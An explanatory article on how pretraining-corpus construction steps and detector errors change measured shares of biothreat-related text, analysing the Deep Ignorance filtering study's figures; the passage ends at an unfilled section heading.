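# How corpus choice and processing stage change measured biothreat-content prevalence

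## What a biothreat-content share measures and how a pretraining corpus is built

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from a pretraining corpus, a collection of text that is usually hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that software splits text into). Most of this text comes from the public web, and a small part of it concerns dangerous pathogens. Some developers now remove such material before training, hoping that a model not trained on it will be of little use to someone planning a biological attack. Researchers who publish their methods report the amount as a biothreat-content share, or prevalence, which is the fraction of a corpus that a given detector flags as relevant to biological threats.

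Measured shares of biothreat content vary widely, even within one study. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered biology out of the training text for a set of mid-sized models. Its keyword list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus, which consists of web pages. After a trained classifier with a strict threshold checked those documents, 0.94% of the corpus stayed flagged. On a second, smaller corpus that includes many academic papers, the keyword list flagged 9.36%, and 2.02% stayed flagged after the classifier. All four figures describe text that had already gone through a long series of removals, so none of them measures how much of the web concerns biological threats.

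### The share as a fraction

The numerator of a share is whatever the detector flags, and the denominator is whatever text remains to count. A detector can be a keyword list, a trained classifier or a language model with written instructions for judging documents. Let $C$ be the corpus, let $d(x)$ equal 1 if the detector flags document $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\ell(x)$ be the length of $x$ in tokens. The share by documents and the share by tokens are then

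$$p_{\text{doc}} = \frac{\sum_{x \in C} d(x)}{|C|}, \qquad p_{\text{tok}} = \frac{\sum_{x \in C} d(x)\,\ell(x)}{\sum_{x \in C} \ell(x)}.$$

The share of documents that a detector flags can differ a good deal from the share of tokens. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open English corpus of about three trillion tokens, in which 38.8 million of the 4,367 million documents are academic papers. A hypothetical detector that flagged every paper and nothing else would give a share of 0.9% by documents and 2.3% by tokens, because a paper averages about 1,800 tokens and a web page about 660.

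Corpus builders also choose what counts as one document. For Dolma's Reddit data, Soldaini and colleagues tried three ways of grouping posts and comments into documents and settled on treating each one separately. Joining them would have kept the same words but produced fewer documents. Document length also affects detection, because a longer document has more places where a match can occur. O'Brien and colleagues ran their classifier over long documents in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

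### One page from crawl to training set

A hospital's web page about avian influenza might contain a menu, a cookie notice, some paragraphs of explanation and a list of references. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has collected over 250 billion pages since 2007 and releases them in snapshots, each a full crawl over its list of starting addresses. These snapshots are the raw crawl, and the hospital page may well appear in dozens of them.

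Text extraction comes next. Common Crawl supplies both a page's HTML and a ready-made plain-text version. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) found that the ready-made version kept too much menu and boilerplate text, so it used a separate tool to extract text from the HTML. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) did the same for its corpus, DCLM, and notes that two other corpora, C4 and Dolma, start from the ready-made text. This choice could affect a biothreat-content share, because a keyword list may match text in a leftover menu, such as the names of a hospital's departments, instead of the article.

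A language identification step then estimates how likely the page is to be in the wanted language. Dolma kept pages with an English score of at least 0.5, which removed 61.7% of the data by size. FineWeb used a threshold of 0.65. The hospital's English page should pass easily, but a Portuguese translation will be removed.

Heuristic filters are rules on surface features such as length, punctuation and repetition, and the corpora start to differ at this stage. Dolma combines a set of rules from an earlier model called Gopher, which tagged 15.23% of characters for removal, with a single rule from C4 against paragraphs that do not end in punctuation, which tagged 22.73%. The C4 rule could remove the hospital page's menu and part of its reference list. Penedo and colleagues tested C4's version of the punctuation rule, found that it alone would remove around 30% of all tokens, and left it out.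 They replaced it with three milder rules that together removed about 22% in their tests.

Deduplication removes copies. Soldaini and colleagues first dropped repeated web addresses, which took out 53.2% of documents, and then exact duplicates of whole documents, which took out another 14.9% of what was left. FineWeb uses a looser test, MinHash, that also catches near copies. The software computes 112 numerical fingerprints from the five-word sequences in each document, sorts them into 14 groups of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on all 8 fingerprints in any group. If two documents have a fraction $s$ of their sequences in common, the chance of a match is

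$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14},$$

which works out at about 5% for $s = 0.5$, 77% for $s = 0.75$ and over 99.9% for $s = 0.9$. So a mirror of the hospital page with a different menu would almost certainly count as a copy, while a rewritten article on the same subject would usually count as new. Applied within each snapshot, this procedure cut FineWeb from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. Applied across all 96 snapshots at once, it left only 4 trillion. The builders chose the first option, which means that FineWeb can hold the same hospital page many times over, once per snapshot.

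A quality filter is a trained classifier that keeps pages resembling a chosen sample of good text. Where developers use one, it tends to be the harshest step after language identification. DCLM (Li et al.) used instruction-style answers and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations as its sample, and kept the top 10% of documents. FineWeb-Edu (Penedo et al.), an offshoot of FineWeb, keeps educational pages. Its filter is a small model trained to reproduce a language model's grades of 460,000 pages for educational value, on a scale from 0 to 5. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Dolma used no quality classifier on its web text, citing earlier arguments against such filters. Whether the hospital page survives a quality filter depends on how closely it resembles the text that filter was trained to keep, which differs between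 corpora.

The page then joins text from other sources in a mixture. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), an NVIDIA study, describes the usual method, in which developers give each source a sampling weight and the weights sum to one. A small source with a large weight can be repeated during training. The biothreat share of the files on disk can therefore differ from the share of the text that the model trains on, and a published figure may refer to either. Parmar and colleagues also classified over 90 Common Crawl snapshots by subject and found science among the least represented domains, which is one reason developers add academic papers.

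Many developers finish with annealing, also called midtraining, a shorter phase on a richer mixture. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then annealed on 50 billion. Half of the annealing tokens came from web pages not used earlier in training, about 23% from academic papers, and most of the rest from encyclopedia articles and instruction data. There is no standard annealing mixture. The DCLM team's final phase was 70% web text and 30% mathematics, so a biology detector would probably flag rather less of it.

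### Where the named corpora stand

Eight corpus names recur in the literature on biothreat filtering and web-text audits, and one of them, DCLM, refers to two quite different things. The table below lists them all. Its descriptions of how C4 and the web part of The Pile were processed follow the summary by Penedo and colleagues.

| Corpus | Contents | Processing | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
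| Common Crawl | Web pages in all languages | None beyond collection | Over 250 billion pages |
| DCLM-Pool | All of Common Crawl before 2023 | Text extraction only | 240 trillion tokens |
| C4 | Web pages from one 2019 snapshot | Language identification, heuristic filters, deduplication of three-line windows | About 170 billion tokens |
| The Pile | Many smaller hand-picked sources plus one Common Crawl snapshot | Web part: language identification, boilerplate removal, quality filter, near-copy deduplication | 300 to 390 billion tokens |
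| Dolma | 81% web text by tokens, plus code, Reddit, papers, books and encyclopedias | Web part: language identification, deduplication, heuristic and toxicity filters, paragraph deduplication | 3.1 trillion tokens |
| FineWeb | Web pages from 96 snapshots | Language identification and heuristic filters, deduplication within each snapshot, further heuristic filters | 15 trillion tokens |
| FineWeb-Edu | The educational part of FineWeb | As FineWeb, then a quality filter | 1.3 trillion tokens |
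| DCLM-Baseline | Web pages from DCLM-Pool | Heuristic filters, deduplication, quality filter | 3.8 trillion tokens |
| peS2o | About 40 million open-access academic papers | Cleaning, filtering and deduplication of papers, with no web crawl involved | 70 billion tokens in Dolma |

The sizes are only roughly comparable. The DCLM paper reports 160 billion tokens for C4, the FineWeb paper 172 billion and the Dolma paper 175 billion, probably in large part because they used different tokenisers. The choice of tokeniser affects a share of tokens much less, because the same tokeniser counts both the biothreat content and the whole corpus. It still has some effect, because technical vocabulary tends to split into more tokens per word than ordinary prose.

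DCLM-Baseline holds 1.6% of the tokens in DCLM-Pool, so a share "in DCLM" is ambiguous unless the writer says which corpus was measured. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used as their main corpus about 410 million documents from a version of DCLM-Baseline that the company Zyphra had deduplicated a second time.

The term "filtered web text" doesn't identify a specific processing stage, because corpus builders filter and deduplicate in different orders. FineWeb applied language and heuristic filters before deduplication and more heuristic filters after it. Dolma removed duplicate URLs and documents before quality filtering, mainly to save computation, and duplicate paragraphs at the end. The *Deep Ignorance* corpus was deduplicated once before the quality filter and again after it.

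The order of heuristic filtering and deduplication can change which pages survive. Suppose the hospital page has a badly formatted mirror. If heuristic filters run first, they discard the mirror and keep the original. If deduplication runs first and happens to keep the mirror, the filters then discard it, and the article disappears from the corpus. How often this happens to pages about pathogens has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from a list of the pipeline's steps.

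### Proxy content and the papers behind the detectors

For the numerator of a biothreat-content share, researchers count proxy content, meaning text that is close to weapons information but is not itself weapons information. No public study counts documents that contain working instructions for a biological weapon, and a public list of such documents would itself be dangerous.

The usual reference point is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous knowledge. For instance, published research on enhanced pathogens counts as a precursor to developing new ones. They placed this material between general biology, which they wanted models to keep knowing, and instructions for making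 weapons, which they left out.

The researchers also tested the proxy against 122 biology questions they had written but considered too sensitive to publish. Two language models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after being trained to lose the relevant knowledge. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more hazardous ones, but much weaker evidence about content shares, because two sets of questions can be equally hard for a model even when the web holds very different amounts of text about each.

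Detectors are built from the papers behind the benchmark questions. Li and colleagues wrote the questions in WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark, using papers from PubMed, the index of biomedical literature, and assembled those papers into a corpus. They meant the corpus for unlearning, which is training a finished model to lose chosen knowledge, and researchers still use it that way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, uses the WMDP corpora as its examples of what a model should forget. O'Brien and colleagues used the same material to build a filter. They had 24,453 papers with proxy content and 66,360 papers on general biology for comparison. For the keyword list, they prompted a language model to extract specialist terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers and then check each term for relevance, which left 6,178 terms. For the classifier, they trained a small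 language model on 198,184 documents, which included both groups of papers and a good deal of other text.

A flag from either detector therefore means that a document resembles, in vocabulary or content, the virology and related literature from which experts drew exam questions. It may be a vaccine trial or a lecture on immunology. An 8.42% share on such a detector measures how much text is close to the topic, and the hazardous share could be smaller by an unknown factor.

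Almost all of the expert-labelled documents are scientific papers, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained on them would do badly on news stories, transcripts or exam papers. They had a language model rewrite the proxy papers in those other forms. They also had a larger model label roughly 75,000 web pages that the keyword list had flagged, and added those to the training and test data. The labels for papers therefore trace back to experts, while those for ordinary web pages, which make up nearly all of the denominator, come from another language model.

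## How the arithmetic of each processing step changes the share

A filter that discards 85% of a web crawl can raise the biothreat-content share, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on whether biothreat documents survive the filter more often, less often or as often as other documents. The total amount removed only limits how far the share can rise. For now, we assume that the detector flags every document with biothreat content and no others.

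### The odds rule

Suppose a corpus holds $N_b$ biothreat documents and $N_o$ others. The share is $p = N_b/(N_b + N_o)$, and the odds are $p/(1-p)$, which equals $N_b/N_o$. A removal step keeps a fraction $r_b$ of the biothreat documents and a fraction $r_o$ of the rest (their retention rates). Writing $p'$ for the share afterwards,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{r_b N_b}{r_o N_o} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r_b}{r_o}.$$

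The last factor is the relative retention. If it equals 1, the share stays the same, whether the step removes 5% or 95% of the corpus.

The rule uses odds because a share can't exceed 100%. With a relative retention of 3, a share of 40% becomes 67%, whereas multiplying the share itself would give 120%. At the low shares found in web text, multiplying the share itself is accurate enough. For example, it turns 0.10% into 0.30%, while the exact rule gives 0.2994%.

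If a step keeps a fraction $r$ of the whole corpus and a fraction $r_b$ of its biothreat content, the biothreat share changes by a factor of $r_b/r$. Since $r_b$ is at most 1, the share can rise by a factor of at most $1/r$. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes heuristic and language filters that cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion, 15.4% of the original number. Those filters could have multiplied the biothreat share by at most 6.5, and only if they had kept every biothreat page. A filter that removed every biothreat page would reduce the share to zero.

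When several steps follow one another, their relative retentions multiply, but the order of the steps can change the retention rates themselves. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the FineWeb pipeline to more than a thousand languages, provides evidence of this. Its developers recorded how many copies each document had before deduplication, then checked how often their later filters removed documents with each number of copies. In French and most of the other languages they checked, the filters removed documents with no copies and documents with a great many copies at above-average rates. A filter's relative retention may therefore differ between a deduplicated corpus and the same corpus before deduplication.

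The rule also works with tokens, which matters for steps that trim documents instead of deleting them. One step in the Olmo 3 pipeline deletes long passages that occur more than once, and it removed 14% of the text but only about 1% of the documents. Such a step can change a share measured in tokens while keeping almost all the same documents. It can also change a share measured in documents if the deleted passage contained the words that the detector was matching.

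### Counting copies

Deduplication is a removal step whose retention rates come from the number of copies. Let the corpus contain $D_b$ distinct biothreat texts with $k_b$ copies each on average, counting the original, and $D_o$ other texts with $k_o$ copies each. Before deduplication the odds are $k_b D_b / k_o D_o$. Afterwards one copy of each text is left, so

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{D_b}{D_o} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{k_o}{k_b}.$$

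Deduplication cut Olmo 3's filtered web text from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, or about four copies per surviving document. Almost all of those documents have nothing to do with biological threats, so $k_o$ must also be close to 4. If biothreat pages had eight copies each, say because health agencies' fact sheets are often reposted, deduplication would have halved their share. If each page had appeared only once, their share would have roughly quadrupled.

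*Primus* (2025) reports a count of this kind for cybersecurity text extracted from FineWeb, which keeps copies of a page from different snapshots. Deduplication reduced the extract's highest-scoring text from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion, a ratio of 5.3. For FineWeb as a whole, Penedo and colleagues reported token counts after deduplication within each snapshot and across all snapshots, and the ratio between them is 5. On these numbers, removing the remaining copies would barely change the share of cybersecurity text. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different matching rules, and the result could easily differ for biology.

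Some kinds of page have more copies than others. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated across snapshots, they started with the newest and worked backwards, so they kept a page from an old snapshot only if no later snapshot had a copy. This removed about 90% of the text in a snapshot from 2013. They trained one model on the remaining text and another on a deduplicated version of the removed text, and the first model did worse. On inspection, the remaining text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. The procedure would have removed the 2013 copy of an avian influenza article that stayed online for ten years, but kept a spam page that soon vanished.

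A researcher can estimate a share from a random sample of a corpus, but the same sample is nearly useless for estimating how many copies each document has. Penedo and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary corpus of 20 trillion tokens, made of 100 identical snapshots, so that every document has 100 copies. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document looks unique. Repeats become common only in samples of around 100 billion tokens, and even in a sample of a trillion tokens, most documents appear no more than eight times. So $k_b$ and $k_o$ have to come from a search of the whole corpus.

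Some developers add copies back after deduplication. The FineWeb2 team removed duplicates across all snapshots, then repeated selected documents up to ten times. It grouped documents by their original number of copies and gave the most repeats to the groups with the lowest removal rate in the later filters. If biothreat documents receive an average of $w_b$ repeats and other documents $w_o$, this multiplies the odds by $w_b/w_o$, so the biothreat-content share can change even after the set of documents is final.

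### Mixing sources

Adding papers or books to web text calls for a weighted average. If source $i$ makes up a fraction $w_i$ of the mixture and has a biothreat-content share of $p_i$, then

$$p_{\text{mix}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The weights can be fractions of documents or fractions of tokens, and the two can be far apart. With $L_i$ for the average length of a document in source $i$, in tokens, the conversion is

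$$w_i^{\text{tok}} = \frac{w_i^{\text{doc}} L_i}{\sum_j w_j^{\text{doc}} L_j}.$$

In the pool of text from which the Olmo 3 developers drew their training data, academic PDFs average about 9,600 tokens and web pages about 840. The PDFs make up 1.0% of the pool's documents but 10.4% of its tokens. Suppose that 5% of the PDFs and 0.30% of all other documents had biothreat content (both figures are invented), and that these biothreat documents were of average length for their source. They would then make up 0.35% of the pool's documents and 0.79% of its tokens.

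Counting by tokens instead of documents doesn't always increase the share of papers in a corpus. In the annealing mixture that O'Brien and colleagues used, the academic collection peS2o supplies 35% of the documents but only 23% of the tokens. Its entries there average 368 tokens, which is closer to the length of an abstract than a full paper, while the web pages average about 1,220. With the same invented shares of 5% for papers and 0.30% for web pages, the overall share for this mixture would be 1.94% by documents and 1.38% by tokens.

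Document length also matters within a source. If the biothreat papers in a collection are twice as long as its average paper, their share of tokens is twice their share of documents. A correct calculation by tokens therefore weights each source by its tokens and uses the biothreat share of those tokens. Using the biothreat share of documents instead gives the right answer only when biothreat documents are of average length for their source.

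### A chain with invented numbers

The table below follows an imaginary crawl of one billion pages through three removal steps and one addition. All of its numbers, including the retention rates, are invented to show the arithmetic. In each removal step, the first percentage is the retention rate for biothreat pages and the second is the rate for other pages.

| Step | Biothreat documents | Other documents | Odds multiplied by | Share |
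|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | | 0.10% |
| Language identification (60%, 45%) | 600,000 | 449,550,000 | 1.33 | 0.13% |
| Deduplication (30%, 40%) | 180,000 | 179,820,000 | 0.75 | 0.10% |
| Quality filter (30%, 10%) | 54,000 | 17,982,000 | 3 | 0.30% |
| Papers added, as 20% of documents, 5% of them biothreat | 279,450 | 22,265,550 | | 1.24% |

The share rises about twelvefold from the first row to the last, even though the detector stays the same and the number of biothreat web pages falls at every removal step, from a million to 54,000. The share rises because the quality filter removes a larger fraction of other pages than of biothreat pages, and because the added papers include 225,450 biothreat documents, about four fifths of the final biothreat count.

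After deduplication, the share is back at exactly 0.10%, although 82% of the pages are gone. The earlier step raised the odds by a third and deduplication cancelled the increase, so someone who measured only the raw crawl and the deduplicated text would wrongly conclude that neither step affected the share.

Developers usually train for a fixed number of tokens, so training on the final corpus can expose a model to more biothreat text even though the corpus has fewer biothreat pages. If document lengths are similar, 500 billion tokens of the final mixture would contain about twelve times as much biothreat text as 500 billion tokens of the raw crawl. The number of pages matters more to someone who has to review or remove them.

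### What detector errors do to a small share

Real detectors miss some biothreat documents and flag some harmless ones. Let $p$ now be the true share and $q$ the share that the detector flags. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the fraction $s$ of biothreat documents that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the fraction of other documents that it flags by mistake. Then

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

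Epidemiologists have used this equation for decades, because medical tests make the same two kinds of error. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. In an earlier validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.1%. With these values, the estimated true prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the observed figure. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and the false-positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people.

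Biothreat content in web text is probably much rarer than HIV was in that survey. If a hypothetical detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate ran on a million documents, 1,000 of which had biothreat content, it would flag 950 of those 1,000 and 9,990 of the other 999,000. The flagged share would be 1.09%, compared with a true share of 0.10%, and 91% of the flags would be wrong.

A detector overstates the share whenever $p$ is below $f/(f + 1 - s)$. For the invented detector this limit is 16.7%, so it would overstate the share in any ordinary web corpus. A lower false-positive rate lowers the limit but doesn't remove the problem. *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* simulated tests for the subtypes of a disease with a false-positive rate of 0.25% and a sensitivity of 80%, for which the limit is 1.2%. Most of the subtypes were rarer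 than that, and their measured prevalence was too high.

Web crawls make the effect extreme because they are so large. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical rare language with 10,000 pages on a web of 100 billion. A classifier that finds 99% of those pages and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the others would collect about 9,900 correct pages and 10 million wrong ones. In practice, half of the text that Caswell and colleagues' classifier labelled as Oromo, a language of East Africa, consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times.

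Prompted language models also make these errors, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same equation to them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified pairs of reviewers' comments as similar or not, and wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. At that rate, it would flag about 3.2% of a collection that contained no similar pairs, so the researchers set any corrected estimate to zero when the flagged share fell below that level. Many biothreat-content shares would be below 3.2%. To establish with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is under 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 harmless documents, drawn at random from the corpus, with no false flags.

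False positives can make a processing step appear to reduce biothreat content when it has not. In the earlier example of a million documents with 10,940 flags, suppose a heuristic filter removes only half of the false positives, perhaps because they are spam pages stuffed with medical keywords. The flagged share drops from 1.09% to 0.60%, but all 1,000 biothreat documents remain and their true share rises very slightly.

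The errors can also hide a real increase. If the invented detector measured the imaginary crawl from the table, it would report 1.09% for the raw crawl and 2.17% for the final mixture. A twelvefold rise would look like a doubling because false flags add about one percentage point to both figures.

This last calculation assumes that the false-positive rate is the same in every corpus, which is unlikely. Caswell and colleagues point out that the rate depends on what the non-target documents are, though not on how common the target is. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list found 98% of the proxy documents in a test set that included web pages, but only 44% of its flags were correct, which implies a false-positive rate of about 69%. On their main web corpus, the list flagged 8.42% of all documents, so its false-positive rate there can't have been higher than that. The harmless documents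 in the test set were largely biology papers and web pages that the list had already flagged, which are much harder to tell from proxy content than an average web page is.

Adding papers to web text is therefore likely to raise the false-positive rate along with the true share. If the hypothetical detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless papers instead of 1%, the measured share of the final mixture would be 2.9% instead of 2.17%, even though the mixture contained the same biothreat documents.

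## The Deep Ignorance study's measurements with one filter on two corpora

O'Brien and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how the measured share of biothreat content depends on the corpus, because they ran the same detectors over two corpora with different contents. The share flagged by their keyword list was 1.1 times as large in the second corpus as in the first. When a classifier with a strict threshold checked the flagged text, the ratio was 2.1. Converting a share from one corpus to the other therefore requires a different factor for each detector.

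Deep Ignorance tested whether a model trained on little text about dangerous biology would still lack that knowledge after later training on the subject. The researchers published the shares to describe how much text each filter removed, not to measure prevalence. The study first appeared in August 2025, and the version that O'Brien and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 gives the same shares.

### The two corpora

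The pretraining corpus is the twice-deduplicated version of DCLM-Baseline, with 409.9 million web pages. The annealing corpus has about 89 million documents, and web pages make up less than a quarter of them.

| Source in the annealing corpus | Documents (millions) | Share of documents | Share of tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| peS2o (academic papers) | 31.1 | 35.0% | 22.9% | 368 |
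| Flan (instructions with answers) | 28.6 | 32.2% | 16.9% | 294 |
| DCLM (web pages) | 20.5 | 23.0% | 50.0% | 1,220 |
| Wikipedia | 6.2 | 6.9% | 7.4% | 596 |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 2.5 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 569 |
| Camel (science questions and answers) | 0.06 | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 500 |

The percentages are based on the sum of the individual sources, which is 100,000 documents lower than the total O'Brien and colleagues report. The difference is too small to matter here.

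This annealing corpus contains more science than most, so its share of biothreat content is probably higher than that of a typical annealing mixture. The researchers modelled it on the one for OLMo 2, an earlier open language model, but added scientific text so that their unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio and any loss of knowledge from filtering would be easy to see.

All the web pages in both corpora had already passed DCLM's filters and deduplication, so the comparison can show the effect of adding papers and other sources to web text, but not the effect of the earlier processing steps.

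### Three settings of the filter

The researchers kept a term on the 6,178-term keyword list only if the proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers. A term could therefore stay on the list even if it was more common in general biology than in proxy content. Many of the terms are ordinary vocabulary in virology and immunology.

It isn't entirely clear how many of the list's terms a document must contain to be flagged. O'Brien and colleagues mostly write that two are enough, and they give the same rule in a blog post about the project. But where the paper reports the percentages of unflagged documents, it describes them as having no more than two terms, which would mean that a flag takes three. The conference version has the same inconsistency. If the published shares follow the three-term rule, the two-term rule would flag more than 8.42% of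 the pretraining corpus and more than 9.36% of the annealing corpus, though how much more is unknown.

The classifier scores only the documents that the keyword list has flagged, giving each a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain proxy content. The researchers used two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.0105. At the lower threshold, a document stays flagged even if the classifier gives it little more than a 1% chance of containing proxy content. They chose the lower threshold to miss as little proxy content as possible, and accepted removing a good deal of harmless text. In explaining this choice, they also mention that it removed about 5% of the annealing corpus, so the 4.96% share at this threshold may partly reflect a decision about how much text to remove.

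The classifier processes only documents that the keyword list has flagged, so it can't recover anything the list misses. The list's 98% detection rate applies only to scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, because the only ordinary web pages in the test set were ones the list had already flagged. How much proxy content the list misses on real web pages is unknown.

### The shares and their ratios

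O'Brien and colleagues report all their shares by documents.

| Detector setting | Pretraining corpus | Annealing corpus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list alone | 8.42% | 9.36% | 1.1 |
| Keyword list, then classifier at 0.0105 | Not reported | 4.96% | Unknown |
| Keyword list, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% | 2.1 |

The two known ratios differ because the keyword list flags some documents that the classifier then clears. At a threshold of 0.5, these documents make up 7.48% of the pretraining corpus and 7.34% of the annealing corpus. The keyword share is the classifier share plus this nearly constant amount, so the keyword ratio is closer to 1. If the classifier's decisions at 0.5 were all correct, the keyword list's false-positive rate would be about 7.5% in both corpora.

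That near-equality is probably a coincidence. Papers should produce more false flags than web pages, but almost a third of the documents in the annealing corpus are Flan items, which average 294 tokens, and a text that short seldom contains two specialist terms. A mixture with the same papers and no instruction data would probably have a higher keyword share and therefore a different ratio to the pretraining corpus.

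We can't calculate a ratio for the 0.0105 threshold because Deep Ignorance doesn't report what share of the pretraining corpus the filter removed at that setting, though the researchers did train models on web text filtered that way. The share must be between 0.94% and 8.42%, so the share removed from the annealing corpus could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 5.3 times the share removed from the pretraining corpus.

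There are no published shares by tokens either, but the study's compute figures allow a rough comparison for the keyword list. Running the classifier on the documents the list flagged took $6.92 \times 10^{19}$ operations for the pretraining corpus and $7.77 \times 10^{18}$ for the annealing corpus, a ratio of 8.9. The pretraining corpus has ten times as many tokens. If the classifier's compute is proportional to the amount of text it reads, flagged documents make up about 1.12 times as large a share of tokens in the annealing corpus as in the pretraining corpus, almost the same as the ratio by documents, 1.11. The calculation doesn't give the token shares themselves, and it can't be repeated for the classifier's own flags.

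The choice of detector matters even more for the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues produced with what they call the weak filter. They removed the 4.96% of annealing documents that the classifier had flagged at a threshold of 0.0105. To keep the amount of scientific text about the same, they replaced these with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. If they replaced documents one for one, the keyword list would still flag about 9.36% of the corpus, the same share as before, and an outside researcher who had only that list would see no sign of filtering. The full two-stage filter would flag none of the corpus.

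O'Brien and colleagues write in their blog post that the keyword list removed about 10% of the training data, which is a loose rounding. The list flagged about 34.5 million documents in the pretraining corpus and 8.3 million in the annealing corpus, or 8.6% of the two combined.

### How many of the flags are correct

On a test set without ordinary web pages, 58% of the keyword list's flags were correct. The figure fell to 44% after O'Brien and colleagues added 7,664 web pages. The list had already flagged every added page, so the 6,637 harmless ones all counted as false flags, and adding a different number of pages would have changed the figure. The drop therefore doesn't show that the list does worse on web text.

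The labels on such pages say more about the corpus than the test score does. Llama 3.3 70B, the language model that the researchers used for labelling, judged 74,865 flagged DCLM pages in all and found proxy content in 8,538 of them, or 11.4%. If these pages are typical of the pages that the keyword list flags, only about one flag in nine is correct on web text, and the pretraining corpus contains

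$$8.42\% \times 0.114 \approx 0.96\%$$

proxy content by Llama's standard. The share that the classifier reports at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.94%. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier learned from most of these labels. It does suggest that the 0.94% figure is close to what one would get by asking Llama to judge every flagged page, at a much lower cost.

The estimate of 11.4% is rough. Llama flagged proxy content in 10.9% of the sampled pages that the researchers used for training and 13.4% of those they set aside for testing. With samples this large, a purely random split would hardly ever produce such a gap, so the selection must have differed in some way. Using 13.4% would raise the estimate for the pretraining corpus to 1.13%.

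Llama also applied a loose standard, since its instructions were to flag borderline texts and to lean towards flagging technical material about COVID. The paper redacts the list of topics that counted as proxy content, so outsiders can't judge how broad it was. A stricter human expert would probably flag fewer of these pages, though no one has checked. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure either detector's accuracy on the two corpora because labelling enough documents would have been too difficult, but they think their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

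The trained models provide some indirect evidence about the documents the classifier cleared. O'Brien and colleagues gave each model the WMDP-Bio questions in two formats, where random guessing would score about 25%. The model trained on unfiltered text averaged 39.7%. Removing every document the keyword list flagged, in both stages of training, lowered the average to 29.9%. Removing only the documents that the classifier also flagged at 0.0105 lowered it to 30.5%.

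Almost all of the drop therefore came from documents that both detectors flagged, as we would expect if the cleared documents contained little of the relevant knowledge. I put only moderate weight on this because each setting has only one model, and differences of less than a percentage point could easily be noise.

The same test would be more informative at the threshold of 0.5, where the classifier clears about eight in nine of the flagged web pages. O'Brien and colleagues have released a model trained on text filtered at that threshold, but they note that the paper does not include its results. It is therefore unclear whether the 0.94% of the pretraining corpus that stayed flagged contains most of the text that teaches a model to answer WMDP-Bio questions, or only the most obvious part of it.

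### What the filter flagged

O'Brien and colleagues also examined a small random sample of the documents that the filter, at the lower threshold of 0.0105, removed from each source in the annealing corpus. The sampled academic papers were mostly biomedical, public-health and virology articles. The two examples they print are abstracts, one on possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease and one on patients with hepatitis B, and neither has any obvious connection with weapons.

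Among web pages, scientific articles were a common source of likely proxy content, and coverage of the COVID-19 pandemic was a common source of false positives. One printed example is a news report on oil prices that mentions a new variant of the virus as a reason for falling demand. The pandemic also led to false positives on Wikipedia, where the filter removed an article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of it.

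Other false flags are harder to explain. Most of the flagged StackExchange documents were probably harmless, including a question about protecting compiled software from reverse engineering. In Flan, the filter removed a set of English-to-French translation exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring. The researchers suspect that translation tasks caused many of its errors in Flan, because they had trained the classifier only on English text.

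These examples suggest that the false-positive rate depends heavily on the source. A chart in the paper supports this by comparing how many documents the keyword list alone removed from each source with how many the two-stage filter removed at 0.0105. The two numbers are fairly close for papers and web pages, but the classifier cleared a large part of the StackExchange documents that the list had flagged. A corpus with a lot of technical question-and-answer text could therefore have a high keyword share and a low classifier share, even if it contained hardly any biology.

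The sample is too small to estimate an error rate for any source. It also covers only the lower threshold, so some of these documents, perhaps including the oil report and the basketball article, might not be among the 2.02% still flagged at 0.5.

### An estimate for academic papers

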